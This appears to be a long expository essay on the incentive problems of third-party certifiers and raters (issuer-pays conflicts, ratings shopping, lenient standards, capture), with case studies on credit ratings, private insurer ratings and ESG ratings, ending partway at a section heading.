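# Certifiers and responsibility raters as monitors: incentive problems, designs that worked, and AI safety auditors

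## Why buyers rely on certifiers, and how a certifier's incentives go wrong

In certification, an outside body attests that a product, site or company meets a standard. It exists because buyers, investors and the public often cannot check for themselves whether a heater is safe, a factory is clean or a company is responsible. The Chicago Board of Trade began grading wheat in 1848, and in 1894 American fire insurers founded the bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee (Dranove and Jin, 2010, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*). Outside bodies now judge bonds, hospitals, forests and, most recently, the companies that build advanced AI systems, and very often the party being judged pays for the assessment.

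Economists sort a product's attributes by when a buyer can learn about them. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search attributes, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience attributes, which a buyer discovers only by using the product. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence attributes, which are "expensive to judge even after purchase". *Credence Services* (Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton, 2014) gives a restaurant meal as an example of a product with all three. The diner reads the price on the menu, discovers the taste by eating, and never learns whether the vegetables were organic.

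*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) separates two situations that economists describe with the word "credence". In the first, buyers can't tell what they need, as when a car owner knows that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. In the second, buyers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it, as with dolphin-friendly tuna. Claims about responsibility are of the second kind. A shirt from a factory with locked fire exits wears just like a shirt from a safe one, and the harm falls on somebody other than the wearer, so buyers can't learn about the fire exits from wearing the shirts. Nearly everyone who uses an AI model is in much the same position when the company says it tested the model thoroughly before release.

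The usual substitutes for inspection work poorly here. Brands rest largely on buyers' past experience, and a warranty needs a failure that the customer can notice. The well-known argument that sellers would voluntarily tell the truth about themselves depends on buyers being able to verify what a seller discloses, and for a credence attribute somebody else has to do the verifying. In that argument, the best seller discloses to stand out from the rest, the second best then has the same reason, and so on until only the worst stays silent. Dranove and Jin call this the unraveling result and list what it requires, including costless disclosure and buyers who assume the worst of any seller who stays silent.

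### Who pays, and who chooses

A monitor may be a certifier, a rater or an auditor. A certifier attests that something meets a standard, usually with a yes or no. A rater grades or ranks companies or securities on a scale. An auditor examines records, sites or systems and reports what it finds, and may leave the verdict to others. The jobs overlap in practice, since certifiers employ auditors and raters read auditors' reports.

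Standards organizations call such outside bodies third parties. *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), defines a first party as an organization assessing itself, a second party as a customer assessing its supplier, and a third party as an independent body with no stake in the outcome. "No stake" is optimistic, because a certifier's revenue comes from its clients. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2011), an earlier edition of the same international standard for bodies that certify management systems, acknowledged this and called it "a potential threat to impartiality".

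Someone other than the company being certified can also pay the certifier. Users can pay through subscriptions or by buying a magazine such as *Consumer Reports*, whose predecessor began testing milk and stockings in 1936. But people can benefit from the information without paying for it. A diner who sees a long queue outside a restaurant doesn't need the guidebook, so guidebook sales may not bring in enough to support the certifier. Insurers have a direct interest in accuracy because they pay for fire damage, but they may not be the only ones paying. Insurers founded the bureau of 1894, yet manufacturers were its paying customers. The state can pay, as it does when a health board inspects kitchens. Donors can pay too, in which case the rater depends on their continued interest instead of on fees from companies or readers.

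Who chooses the certifier matters at least as much as who pays. The 2011 standard lists intimidation as a threat to impartiality and gives the fear of being replaced as an example. Only someone with the power to replace the certifier can cause that fear. A factory that must pay for an audit but cannot pick or dismiss the auditor has lost most of its influence over the auditor. Some companies pay assessors nothing but still decide which assessors come in, what they see and whether they come back.

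### Four ways the judgement goes wrong

An issuer-pays conflict arises when the party being rated pays the rater, which gives the rater a reason to please it. The name comes from bond markets, where the issuer of a bond pays the agency that rates it. Many people report honestly on those who pay them, but the pressure to please grows with dependence on the client. ACCREDIA (2019), the Italian body that supervises certifiers, treats a certifier with a single or dominant client as a heightened risk. Disclosing the conflict helps less than one might expect. Dranove and Jin cite research by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggesting that people discount conflicted advice too little, and that advisers who have disclosed a conflict feel freer to exaggerate.

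Ratings shopping means seeking several judgements, or sounding out several raters, and publishing only the most favourable. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a market in which the issuer sees the proposed rating first and pays only if it wants the rating made public. Shopping can mislead buyers even if every rater is honest. If raters err in both directions, the issuer publishes the rating with the most flattering error, and the distortion grows with the number of raters it can try.

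In lenient-standards competition the certifiers or standard-setters themselves move the bar, winning clients by being easier to satisfy. Dranove and Jin give the example of inspectors who test car exhausts: a name for easy passes brings in drivers. Reputation is supposed to keep certifiers honest, and here it does the opposite, because the customers whose opinion counts are those who want to pass. A certifier does need some credibility, or its certificate is worth nothing to anyone. Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, work out the balance for a certifier without rivals and find that its profit first rises and then falls as its reputation for accuracy improves, since a very accurate certifier can frighten away the weaker sellers. The most profitable certifier is therefore fairly accurate and no more. (Some also reveal only a pass or a fail, and *Opacity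 and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that coarse grades can at least reduce what a producer would pay in bribes.)

An intermediary is captured when it gradually comes to serve the interests of those it judges, through money, access, jobs or seats on its board. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, uses the word more narrowly, for a certifier that takes a bribe to certify quality, but in his cases the bribe is seldom a direct cash payment. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's false accounts, was allegedly rewarded with other lucrative work. The reward can also be a job. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that a firm may prefer to influence regulators by hiring them later, because the hiring is public and shows current regulators that the firm rewards leniency. Strausz regards actual cases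 of capture as relatively rare, which may be right, but he can count only the cases that became known.

### What a pass is worth

All of these failures reduce how much a reader can learn from the verdict. A verdict is informative if it should change the reader's estimate of the true condition, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change.

If 50 of 100 plants are clean and 50 are dirty, a buyer who can't tell them apart has a 50% chance of choosing a clean one. If a certifier passes every clean plant and 10% of the dirty ones, it certifies 55 plants, 50 of them clean, so a certified plant has a 91% chance of being clean. If it instead passes 80% of the dirty plants, it certifies 90 plants and the chance falls to 56%.

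The general form is easiest in odds:

odds of clean after a pass = odds of clean before × (pass rate of clean plants ÷ pass rate of dirty plants)

The last term is 10 for the strict certifier and 1.25 for the lax one. If it were 1, the certificate would give buyers no information. Bolton and colleagues' model has an equivalent threshold: a rater's private signal about an investment is right with some known probability, and it is informative only if that probability exceeds one half.

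A fail from the lax certifier is as reliable as one from the strict certifier, because neither ever fails a clean plant. The lax certifier just issues fewer fails, 10 instead of 45. Its leniency makes its passes less reliable, and passes are what companies print on their packaging.

The same certifier, working just as strictly, also gives much weaker assurance in a mostly dirty industry than in a mixed one. If only ten of the hundred plants are clean, the strict certifier passes those ten and nine dirty ones, so a certified plant has a 53% chance of being clean.

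A buyer also can't identify a lax certifier from its pass rate. A certifier that passes 90 of 100 plants could be a lax one in an industry where half the plants are dirty, or a strict one in an industry where about 89 are clean. Telling them apart requires a back-check, in which a separate team that gains nothing from the result measures some of the plants again. Few certifiers volunteer for back-checks.

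### When a false pass pays

Suppose a certifier finds that a client's plant violates the standard. It can report the violation and risk losing the client, or issue a false pass and risk exposure. Looking only at money, it does better to be honest when

chance of detection × business lost on detection > chance of losing the client × value of the client

In a hypothetical example of this condition, the client is worth 100,000 in future fees, and a strict report drives it away with probability 0.4, so honesty has an expected cost of 40,000. A detected false pass would cost the certifier 2,000,000 in future business. The certifier is therefore indifferent when the chance of detection is 2%, and gains from a false pass when it is lower. At 1%, the expected cost of lying is 20,000, and at 5% it is 100,000.

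The threshold depends heavily on how much the client is worth. If the client is worth 1,000,000 instead, all else equal, the chance of detection has to exceed 20% before honesty is more profitable. This illustrates ACCREDIA's worry about dominant clients. Bolton and colleagues get the same result in their model of rating agencies, which are more prone to inflate the ratings of large or repeat issuers.

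Competition reduces the future business a certifier stands to lose by lying. A certifier that shares its market with four equals has perhaps a fifth as much to lose. With 400,000 at stake instead of 2,000,000, giving the original client a false pass is profitable at any detection rate below 10%. Strausz concludes from this kind of reasoning that honest certification is something of a natural monopoly, because a certifier that serves the whole market has the most to lose by lying.

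His model also shows how demanding the condition is in favourable circumstances. Quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and buyers pay what they believe the quality to be. The certifier charges p and spends c on each inspection. If buyers trust it, producers with quality of at least 2p come for certification, which gives the certifier an expected profit of (1 − 2p)(p − c) per period. A poor producer can sell uncertified for p, or for 1 with a false top grade, and so will offer a bribe of up to 1 − p. The certifier values that bribe at λ(1 − p), where λ is at most 1 because disguised bribes lose value on the way. With δ as the weight that the certifier puts on next period's money relative to today's, honesty holds if

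δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − 2p)(p − c) ≥ λ(1 − p)

The left side is the value of all future honest business, and the right side is the best bribe on offer. If inspections are free, bribes are lossless and the certifier charges the ordinary monopoly price of one quarter, δ must be at least 6/7, or about 0.86, for the certifier to stay honest. A somewhat less patient certifier can stay honest only by charging more than the monopoly price, which reduces its future profits but reduces the bribe by more. In this model, a low price is therefore some reason to suspect the certifier.

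This holds even though Strausz assumes that buyers always discover the true quality once they have used the product, and that they never trust a certifier again after one false certificate. Those assumptions are reasonable for wine, but wearing a shirt doesn't reveal whether the factory that made it has adequate fire exits. Detection then depends on an accident, a leak or a second inspection. Reputation is therefore weakest at keeping certifiers honest about the attributes that lead buyers to rely on them.

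Even when a certifier is caught, the penalty may be smaller than in that calculation. Dranove and Jin note that outsiders can take a long time to distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate one, and a certifier can build a good reputation and then exploit it. Negligence makes the distinction even harder to draw. In January 2002 the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle because a laboratory had botched 40,000 tests for BSE (mad cow disease). Strausz attributes this mainly to cost-cutting by the laboratory, with producers aware of the sloppy procedures. Because the laboratory saved money by skipping work, producers could get a false pass without asking for one.

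The condition also leaves out reasons to be honest other than future fees. Many inspectors will not sign a false report at any price, and professions try to cultivate this honesty. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) mentions the Hippocratic Oath and its counterpart in law as protections against inadequate treatment. The law may protect buyers more than the oath does. In a laboratory market for credence goods with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues found that efficiency depended heavily on whether sellers were liable for inadequate quality, but little on whether they could build a reputation.

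However, the experiment tested sellers, not certifiers, and its liability rule made it impossible for a seller to deliver too little. No court can rule out false passes in this way, because a plaintiff has to discover one before suing over it. Liability therefore raises the penalty for being caught but does little to raise the chance of being caught, except by giving the people who were harmed a reason to investigate.

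## Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Paid ratings ought to work well for bonds, because a default is public and anyone can look up who rated the bond. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. They grade bonds from AAA downwards in steps called notches, and BBB− and above counts as investment grade.

For the first sixty years, investors paid for credit ratings. John Moody published his first ratings in 1909, in a book that graded railroad bonds. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) shows that he worked largely from public information and that no regulation used his grades. Even so, yields rose on bonds that he graded lower than the market had expected. Investors evidently found ratings useful before any issuer paid for one or any rule required one.

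Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Q. How do the rating agencies earn their living?* gives "no definitive answer" as to why, but offers some leading explanations. One is that fast photocopiers had become common, so one subscriber could copy the ratings manual for many others. This greatly worsened the free riding that any seller of information faces. The agencies may also have realised, belatedly, that issuers needed ratings to sell bonds to regulated institutions and would pay for them.

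Bank supervisors had used ratings since the 1930s, which supports the second explanation. The better-known rule dates from 1975, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a category of officially recognised agencies, the Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations, whose ratings counted for regulatory purposes. That was too late to explain the switch, because both agencies were already charging issuers. The new category did protect them from competition. According to Bolton and colleagues, it began with seven firms, mergers reduced these to three, and the SEC admitted no newcomer until 2003.

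### What the switch did to ratings

Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did, which gave researchers a natural comparison. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in bond quality can't explain this, since it would have raised Moody's ratings as well.

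S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the issuer's borrowing cost by roughly 10 basis points (a tenth of a percentage point), saving the issuer $51,000 a year at the time. The increase was concentrated in bonds that probably brought higher fees or had lower credit quality, which is where one would expect a conflict of interest to affect ratings.

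Higher ratings are not necessarily worse, though. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same switches and found that the agencies predicted default more accurately and promptly, relative to investor-paid agencies, after they began charging issuers. He attributes this to issuers sharing private information with the raters they hire. If so, S&P's earlier ratings may have been too low because its analysts knew less.

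The two accounts are hard to separate. Private information should matter most for weak borrowers, so Bonsall's account also predicts larger increases for bonds of low credit quality. It is less obvious why that account would predict them for bonds with high fees. The fee could easily both give S&P better information and make it more reluctant to disappoint the client.

### How honest raters produce inflated ratings

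The 1974 comparison is about how generously a single agency rated. Issuers can also get inflated ratings by shopping among agencies, even when every agency is honest, and a short calculation shows the size of this effect.

Suppose a bond's true quality is 10 on some scale, and each agency estimates it honestly, with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. If the issuer asks one agency and always publishes its rating, the published rating averages 10. If the issuer asks two and publishes the higher rating, that rating is too low only when both agencies err downwards, which happens a quarter of the time. The higher of two ratings averages 0.56 units too high, and the highest of three averages 0.85 too high. Each agency could still prove from its complete files that its estimates are right on average, because the bias comes from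 the issuer leaving half or two thirds of the estimates unpublished.

For two agencies the general formula is

average inflation = typical error × √((1 − r) ÷ π)

where r is the correlation between the agencies' errors. If both agencies always make the same mistake, r is 1 and shopping gains nothing. If they disagree more widely, the inflation grows in proportion.

This helps explain why inflation became conspicuous only in the 2000s, although issuers had paid for ratings since the early 1970s. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2008) argue that securities had become more complex. Agencies nearly agree on a plain corporate bond. With a typical error of 0.1 units, a second opinion gains the issuer only 0.06, which may not cover the fee. Their estimates for a complicated bundle of mortgages vary much more, and at a typical error of two units the gain is 1.13, which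 makes shopping well worthwhile. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, every agency remains unbiased.

In practice, agencies did not always leave the choice to chance. Skreta and Veldkamp quote Tom McGuire, a former Moody's executive, who said that a bank unhappy with its rating "can either tweak the numbers or try its luck with a competitor". An investor who knew that a bank had asked two agencies could correct the rating by subtracting 0.56. But Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2008 that the market didn't know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

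### Investors who take ratings at face value

Some investors will not correct for inflated ratings even if they can. Bolton and colleagues divide investors into sophisticated ones, who understand the agencies' incentives, and trusting ones, who accept ratings as they are. Trusting investors need not be foolish. A pension fund manager whose pay barely depends on returns has little reason to investigate a rating, and even less if a rule allows the fund to buy only highly rated securities.

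With these investors in the market, adding a second agency can make matters worse. Suppose half of all investments are good and each agency's private signal is right 90% of the time. If one honest agency rates everything and publishes every rating, an investment rated good has a 90% chance of being good. With two honest agencies whose errors are independent, 99% of good investments and 19% of bad ones get at least one good rating, and the issuer can hide a bad one. An investor who sees a good rating and knows nothing about the other agency should now put the chance that the investment is good at 84%.

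If the issuer had to publish both ratings, two good ones would put the chance at almost 99%. Investors lose the value of the second opinion because the issuer can suppress it. Bolton and colleagues find that for many parameter values a market with two agencies is less efficient than a market with one, and that in a two-period version of the model it is less efficient for all parameter values.

In the model, agencies also have a reason to inflate ratings deliberately in good times. An agency that gets a bad signal about an investment weighs the fee against the chance of exposure, which happens only if the investment really is bad and then defaults. If signals are right 90% of the time and 20% of bad investments default, that chance is 18%. In a boom, when perhaps only 5% of bad investments default, it falls to 4.5%. If exposure would cost the agency ten times the fee, the expected cost of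 inflating the rating is 1.8 times the fee in ordinary times and 0.45 times the fee in the boom. The agency is therefore honest in ordinary times and inflates in the boom, which is also when the most investors are likely to be trusting.

*Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) presents a model in which concern for reputation prevents this only if a large enough share of the agency's income comes from sources other than complex products. An agency that mostly rates ordinary corporate bonds risks that income whenever it inflates the rating of a mortgage deal. If complex products become its main business, it is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates their ratings every time. The model can produce cycles in which the agency rates accurately until investors trust it, then inflates ratings to earn more fees. Income from complex products grew quickly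 before the crisis, and Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006, during the boom in structured finance.

### The evidence from the boom

The most direct evidence comes from collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools debts, often including slices of other mortgage securities, and sells claims on the pool in tranches ranked by priority, with the top tranche losing money last. The larger the tranche an agency will rate AAA, the more the bank earns from the deal.

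*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared the size of the AAA tranches in 916 CDOs with the size implied by a leading rating agency's own model. The agency often made adjustments outside the model that enlarged the AAA tranche. The CDOs that did worst in the model received the largest adjustments, and those with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default-rate standard for AA. When both problems are taken into account, the average AAA tranche had the protection appropriate to a BBB rating.

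The adjustments predicted more downgrades, whereas adjustments based on real information that the model left out should have predicted fewer. One analyst wrote in an April 2007 e-mail that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The agencies also depended heavily on a few customers. In an SEC sample that Bolton and colleagues cite, 12 banks arranged 80% of the subprime mortgage deals and 11 arranged 92% of the subprime CDOs. He, Qian and Strahan found that agencies rated the structured products of large issuers more favourably.

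Competition seems to have made ratings worse in the corporate bond market as well, though the evidence is less settled. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared industries where Fitch became a serious third competitor at different speeds. Where Fitch gained share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings matched bond yields less closely and predicted default less well. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no inflation once they accounted for unobserved differences between industries. Fitch may have grown in industries where ratings would have risen anyway.

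Entry can also raise standards. A.M. Best had a monopoly on rating insurance companies when S&P entered the market. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*, found that S&P required more than A.M. Best did for a similar grade, and that the better insurers within each A.M. Best grade sought an S&P rating. Those insurers wanted to distinguish themselves from weaker companies with the same grade, which required a stricter rater. An entrant can therefore profit from strictness if buyers notice it, but CDO buyers who only needed a AAA rating had no interest in strictness.

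In defense of issuer-pays, the Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs rated in this period, higher-rated ones defaulted less often over ten years. This is evidence that the ratings contained some information, but not that each rating matched the security's risk. An agency that rated every security three notches too high would still rank them perfectly, but an investor who relied on AAA to mean a negligible risk of loss would have lost money.

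### The assignment board

In June 2008 the New York attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three agencies under which issuers would pay for a rating in advance, whatever the result. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, because it keeps the fee after a bad one, but issuers can still shop around for the best rating. Bolton and colleagues therefore also propose compulsory publication of every rating an issuer requests, and oversight of methods, since an agency that has already been paid may spend less on the analysis. Even with compulsory publication, issuers could work out informally which agency would be most lenient and request a rating only from that one.

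Taking the choice of agency away from the issuer would deal with both kinds of shopping. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken and Roger Wicker that would have created a board, overseen by the SEC, to choose which agency gave a structured product its first rating. The issuer would still have paid, but it would have lost the power to hire a lenient agency or drop a strict one. Researchers were testing this change on factory auditors in Gujarat at about the same time.

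The board was never created, because the final Dodd-Frank Act left the decision to the SEC, which could keep studying the question. When the House and Senate reconciled their bills, they replaced the board with a study. The Act also told the SEC to adopt the Senate's system afterwards, as it judged necessary or appropriate, unless an alternative would serve the public better. The SEC's staff published the study in December 2012 and recommended a round-table discussion, which the SEC held in May 2013. In 2014 the SEC tightened its rules on the rating agencies' internal controls and disclosures but did not create an assignment system.

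*Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, from stories.finance, also makes a serious argument against the board, which is that removing an agency's reason to inflate ratings gives it neither the incentive nor the ability to be accurate. Its test case is S&P's rating of subprime securities from July 2007 to June 2009, when S&P had no commercial reason to inflate its ratings. The point about incentives is sound and close to Bolton and colleagues' worry about fees paid in advance. An agency that receives its share of assignments however well it performs has little reason to invest in better analysis, so a board would need to track accuracy and send more work to the agencies that do well. The test case is weaker evidence, because an agency reviewing its own earlier ratings during a crisis has a reputation to protect and possible lawsuits to worry about, and a newly assigned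 agency would have neither problem.

### When investors pay

If payment by issuers is the problem, having investors pay again looks like the natural remedy. Egan-Jones, a small agency founded in 1995, is paid mainly by investors. *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (Xia 2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began covering it. Afterwards, S&P's ratings responded more to credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information. Fitch's growth, by contrast, had coincided with ratings becoming less responsive to credit risk and less informative. Xia argues that S&P had more reason to worry about its reputation once investors could compare its ratings with those of an agency that did not depend on issuers.

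Investors, however, can also benefit from inflated ratings. Many must hold more capital against lower-rated bonds, or may not buy them at all, so they can gain from a risky bond that pays a high yield but carries a safe rating. In *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which is consistent with catering to such clients. Fazeli concludes that rules based on ratings create demand for inflated ratings whoever pays the agency.

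The Dodd-Frank Act required federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, but the states, which are the main regulators of American insurers, kept ratings in theirs. The states coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). According to NAIC material, since 2004 the association has converted a recognised agency's rating directly into the grade that determines how much capital an insurer must hold. For a bond rated around CCC, the capital charge is 23.8% of its value.

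### Private ratings

The most recent test of investor-pays is in private ratings, which an agency gives to an issuer or a few other parties and never publishes. *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (Callahan, 2025) explains that insurers use them widely. S&P Global (2026) reported that bonds with private ratings made up 9.7% of the bonds US life insurers bought in a single quarter, nearly $30 billion worth. Most of the growth in private ratings has been at specialised firms rather than the large agencies. Institutional Investor cites International Monetary Fund figures showing that the big three rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while specialised firms increased their total from about 2,000 to about 7,000.

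In *The transformation of the life insurance industry*, a 2025 study for the Bank for International Settlements, Aquilina, Garavito and colleagues warn that the secrecy of private ratings prevents outside checks and makes ratings shopping easier, and that smaller agencies may have commercial reasons to give generous ratings. They report that insurers linked to private equity firms relied on private ratings for 23% of their investments in late 2024, compared with 8% for other insurers.

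Insurers say they use private ratings for a different reason, to keep sensitive information confidential. Drexler and Polacek (2026) compare the two explanations in *Market Knows Best*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. In 2017 the NAIC proposed replacing six broad capital categories with 20 finer ones, and the change took effect in 2021. Under the old system an A− bond carried the same capital charge as an AAA bond, so insurers that held more of the riskier bonds within each category faced the largest increases. If confidentiality were the motive, these insurers should have adopted private ratings at about the same rate as other insurers. They adopted them faster, and among large insurers the difference was visible as early as 2018. Life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew tenfold, to $478 billion in 2025.

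Drexler and Polacek then estimated how inflated the ratings were. When insurers bought new bonds, the privately rated ones yielded 126 basis points more than similar publicly rated bonds, so the market regarded them as riskier. Part of that gap compensates buyers for bonds being hard to sell, which credit ratings aren't meant to measure. Judging by how the bonds later performed, Drexler and Polacek put the inflation at about one notch overall and three notches among investment-grade bonds. They treat the investor as the one who pays for these ratings, and contrast their result with earlier research that found investor-paid ratings more conservative. Who pays is less clear-cut in practice, because Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), one of the smaller agencies, discloses income from issuers and underwriters as well as insurers.

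Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School reached a similar conclusion in May 2026. They found that insurers recorded losses on privately rated bonds twice as often as on publicly rated bonds with the same grade, yet agencies downgraded the private ones less often. Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), replying for KBRA, object that an accounting loss is not a default, that a one-dollar loss counts the same as a loss of millions in the study, and that its data don't show which agency rated which bond. They add that the extra capital called for in the study, around $4 billion, is only about 0.5% of the industry's capital.

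KBRA has an obvious interest in the answer, but several of these objections are good. The last is less reassuring than it sounds, because a few insurers could have large exposures even if the industry average is low. Cox and colleagues also say that the strongest evidence concerns bonds below investment grade, about a tenth of the private portfolio, whereas Drexler and Polacek found more ratings inflation in investment-grade bonds. The direction of the bias now seems fairly well established, but it is still unclear how large it is and which bonds it affects most.

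An earlier attempt to measure it had a selection problem. The NAIC examined 109 securities that its own staff had graded and that later received a private rating. The private ratings were 2.74 notches higher on average, and The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* gives the gap as 3.01 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. The Royal Gazette reported that the NAIC withdrew the study after the industry objected. KBRA complained that the sample covered only 109 of 8,152 securities, but how the securities entered the sample is a bigger problem than their number. An owner has the most reason to seek a second rating when the first was unluckily low, so the second would tend to be higher even if every rater were honest, which makes the study better evidence of ratings shopping than of lax agencies.

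Egan-Jones, whose coverage had coincided with better ratings at S&P, is now a leading supplier of private ratings. It said it rated more than 3,000 private deals in 2025 with about 20 analysts, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026). That is about three deals per analyst each week. In November 2025 Bloomberg's *Egan-Jones Probed by SEC Over Its Credit Ratings Practices* (2025) reported that the SEC was investigating whether the firm's executives had put improper commercial pressure on its ratings. The firm was also trying to regain the right to rate government debt and asset-backed securities, which it had lost in a ban more than a decade earlier, according to Bloomberg's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026).

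In March 2026 the SEC (2026) also refused to exempt Egan-Jones from a rule that bars an agency from rating a client that provides 10% or more of its revenue. Bloomberg's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) explains that the firm had asked for relief after one client requested an unusually large number of ratings. The rule addresses the same danger that ACCREDIA sees in a certifier with one dominant client, and it also applies when the client is an investor. Xia's results are compatible with these later troubles, because the investors whose subscriptions once supported Egan-Jones wanted early warning of losses, while an insurer that needs a rating for its regulator may want something different.

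Regulators have begun to check the ratings they use. In the European Union, the markets regulator ESMA (2026) has asked for evidence on private ratings and may adjust its rules. In the United States, Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026), in *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims*, concede that the NAIC had relied on recognised agencies "with no oversight" of its own. The NAIC's staff can now flag a rating that looks unreasonable, request documents from the insurers that hold the security, and grade the security themselves. If their grade differs from the agency's by at least three notches, they can ask a group of state regulators to set the rating aside. The process was due to start in January 2026 and was delayed, but NAIC minutes from later that year record that it is operational.

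This gives agencies a check they had lacked in the private market, with their ratings reviewed by people who gain nothing from a high rating. However, the review's threshold is generous. A rating would pass even if it were inflated by two notches, as the Columbia researchers assumed in their capital estimate, or by one, which was Drexler and Polacek's overall figure.

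## ESG ratings and the raters' other business

An ESG rating grades a company on environmental, social and governance matters, such as its emissions, its treatment of workers and the independence of its board. The first ESG raters opened in the 1980s and served a small group of clients, including religious investors. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) reports that by 2020 more than 3,000 investors with over $100 trillion in assets had promised to use ESG information. By then, established financial companies had bought many of the early raters.

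A credit rater estimates the chance of default, whereas an ESG rater must also decide what good performance means. Unlike credit raters, ESG raters usually charge the investors who use their ratings, so Berg and colleagues conclude that ratings shopping isn't a problem in this market. But many ESG raters belong to groups that sell something else, which creates other conflicts of interest. There is also no public event comparable to a default that exposes a bad ESG rating.

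### From indicators to a score

A rater builds a score by choosing which attributes to cover, picking indicators to measure each one, and weighting the results. The six large raters that Berg and colleagues studied used between 38 and 282 indicators each. For water, Refinitiv had indicators for use, recycling and discharge, while Sustainalytics scored how intensively a company used water and what programmes it had for managing it. A company that used a lot of water but had a good water policy could do well on one of these indicators and badly on another.

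In a hypothetical example, one rater gives a company 80 for water and 70 for labour practices, based on staff turnover, for an average of 75. A second rater also gives it 80 for water but judges labour practices by the number of court cases and gives it 30, which lowers the average to 55. The second rater also covers lobbying, where the company scores 20. With equal weights, the average of all three scores would be 43, but the second rater gives lobbying half the weight of the others, so its final score is 48. The final scores of 75 and 48 can differ this much even if both raters applied their methods without error.

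### Why investors pay

About two thirds of ESG raters charge investors and one third charge issuers, according to a 2022 ESMA survey. In *Who should pay for ESG ratings?*, Lovo and Olivier (2026) compare the revenue a rater could earn from each group to explain why who pays for ESG ratings differs from who pays for credit ratings.

In their model, some investors care only about money, while a fraction ω are socially responsible and also dislike the company's emissions. Before a rating, nobody knows how high those emissions will be. This makes the shares riskier for socially responsible investors, who face uncertainty about emissions as well as profits. The rater can observe the emissions and always reports them truthfully. It can charge the company to publish the result for everyone, or sell a report to individual investors.

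The company will pay only if it expects publication to raise its share price, which depends on what the socially responsible investors are doing. If they own the shares, a rating removes part of their risk, so they buy more and the price rises. If they are betting against the company by selling shares short, a rating makes that bet safer too, so they sell more and the price falls. Publication raises the expected price if

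expected emissions < γσ² ÷ (1 − ω)

where emissions are measured by what they cost a socially responsible investor per share, γ is investors' aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the company's profits. The right side is the discount at which the ordinary investors would be willing to hold every share themselves. Socially responsible investors buy if they mind the emissions less than that, because the shares then look cheap to them.

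In Lovo and Olivier's example, which sets γ = 3 and σ² = 0.1, a company with expected emissions of 0.5 gains from publication once socially responsible investors make up more than 40% of the market. A company with expected emissions of 1.5 gains only once they exceed 80%.

Revenue from selling to investors is limited for a different reason. When subscribers trade on the report, the share price begins to reveal its contents, so other investors can learn from the price without subscribing. Beyond a certain point, additional socially responsible investors therefore bring the rater no extra revenue. The rater earns more by charging investors when few of them care about emissions or the company is dirty, and by charging the company otherwise. Credit ratings are the extreme case, because every investor cares about default.

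If this is right, issuer-pays should spread as more investors come to care about ESG, and the present arrangement may be temporary. Under issuer-pays, the dirtiest companies would tend to go unrated. The usual unraveling argument wouldn't apply to them, because in the model a company decides whether to buy a rating before it knows its own emissions, so the lack of a rating reveals nothing about those emissions. Lovo and Olivier also find that the presence of a rater encourages companies to cut emissions whoever pays, most strongly when the market contains both kinds of investor. But they assume a truthful rater, so their model can't be used to judge whether charging companies would make ESG ratings less honest.

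### How much raters disagree

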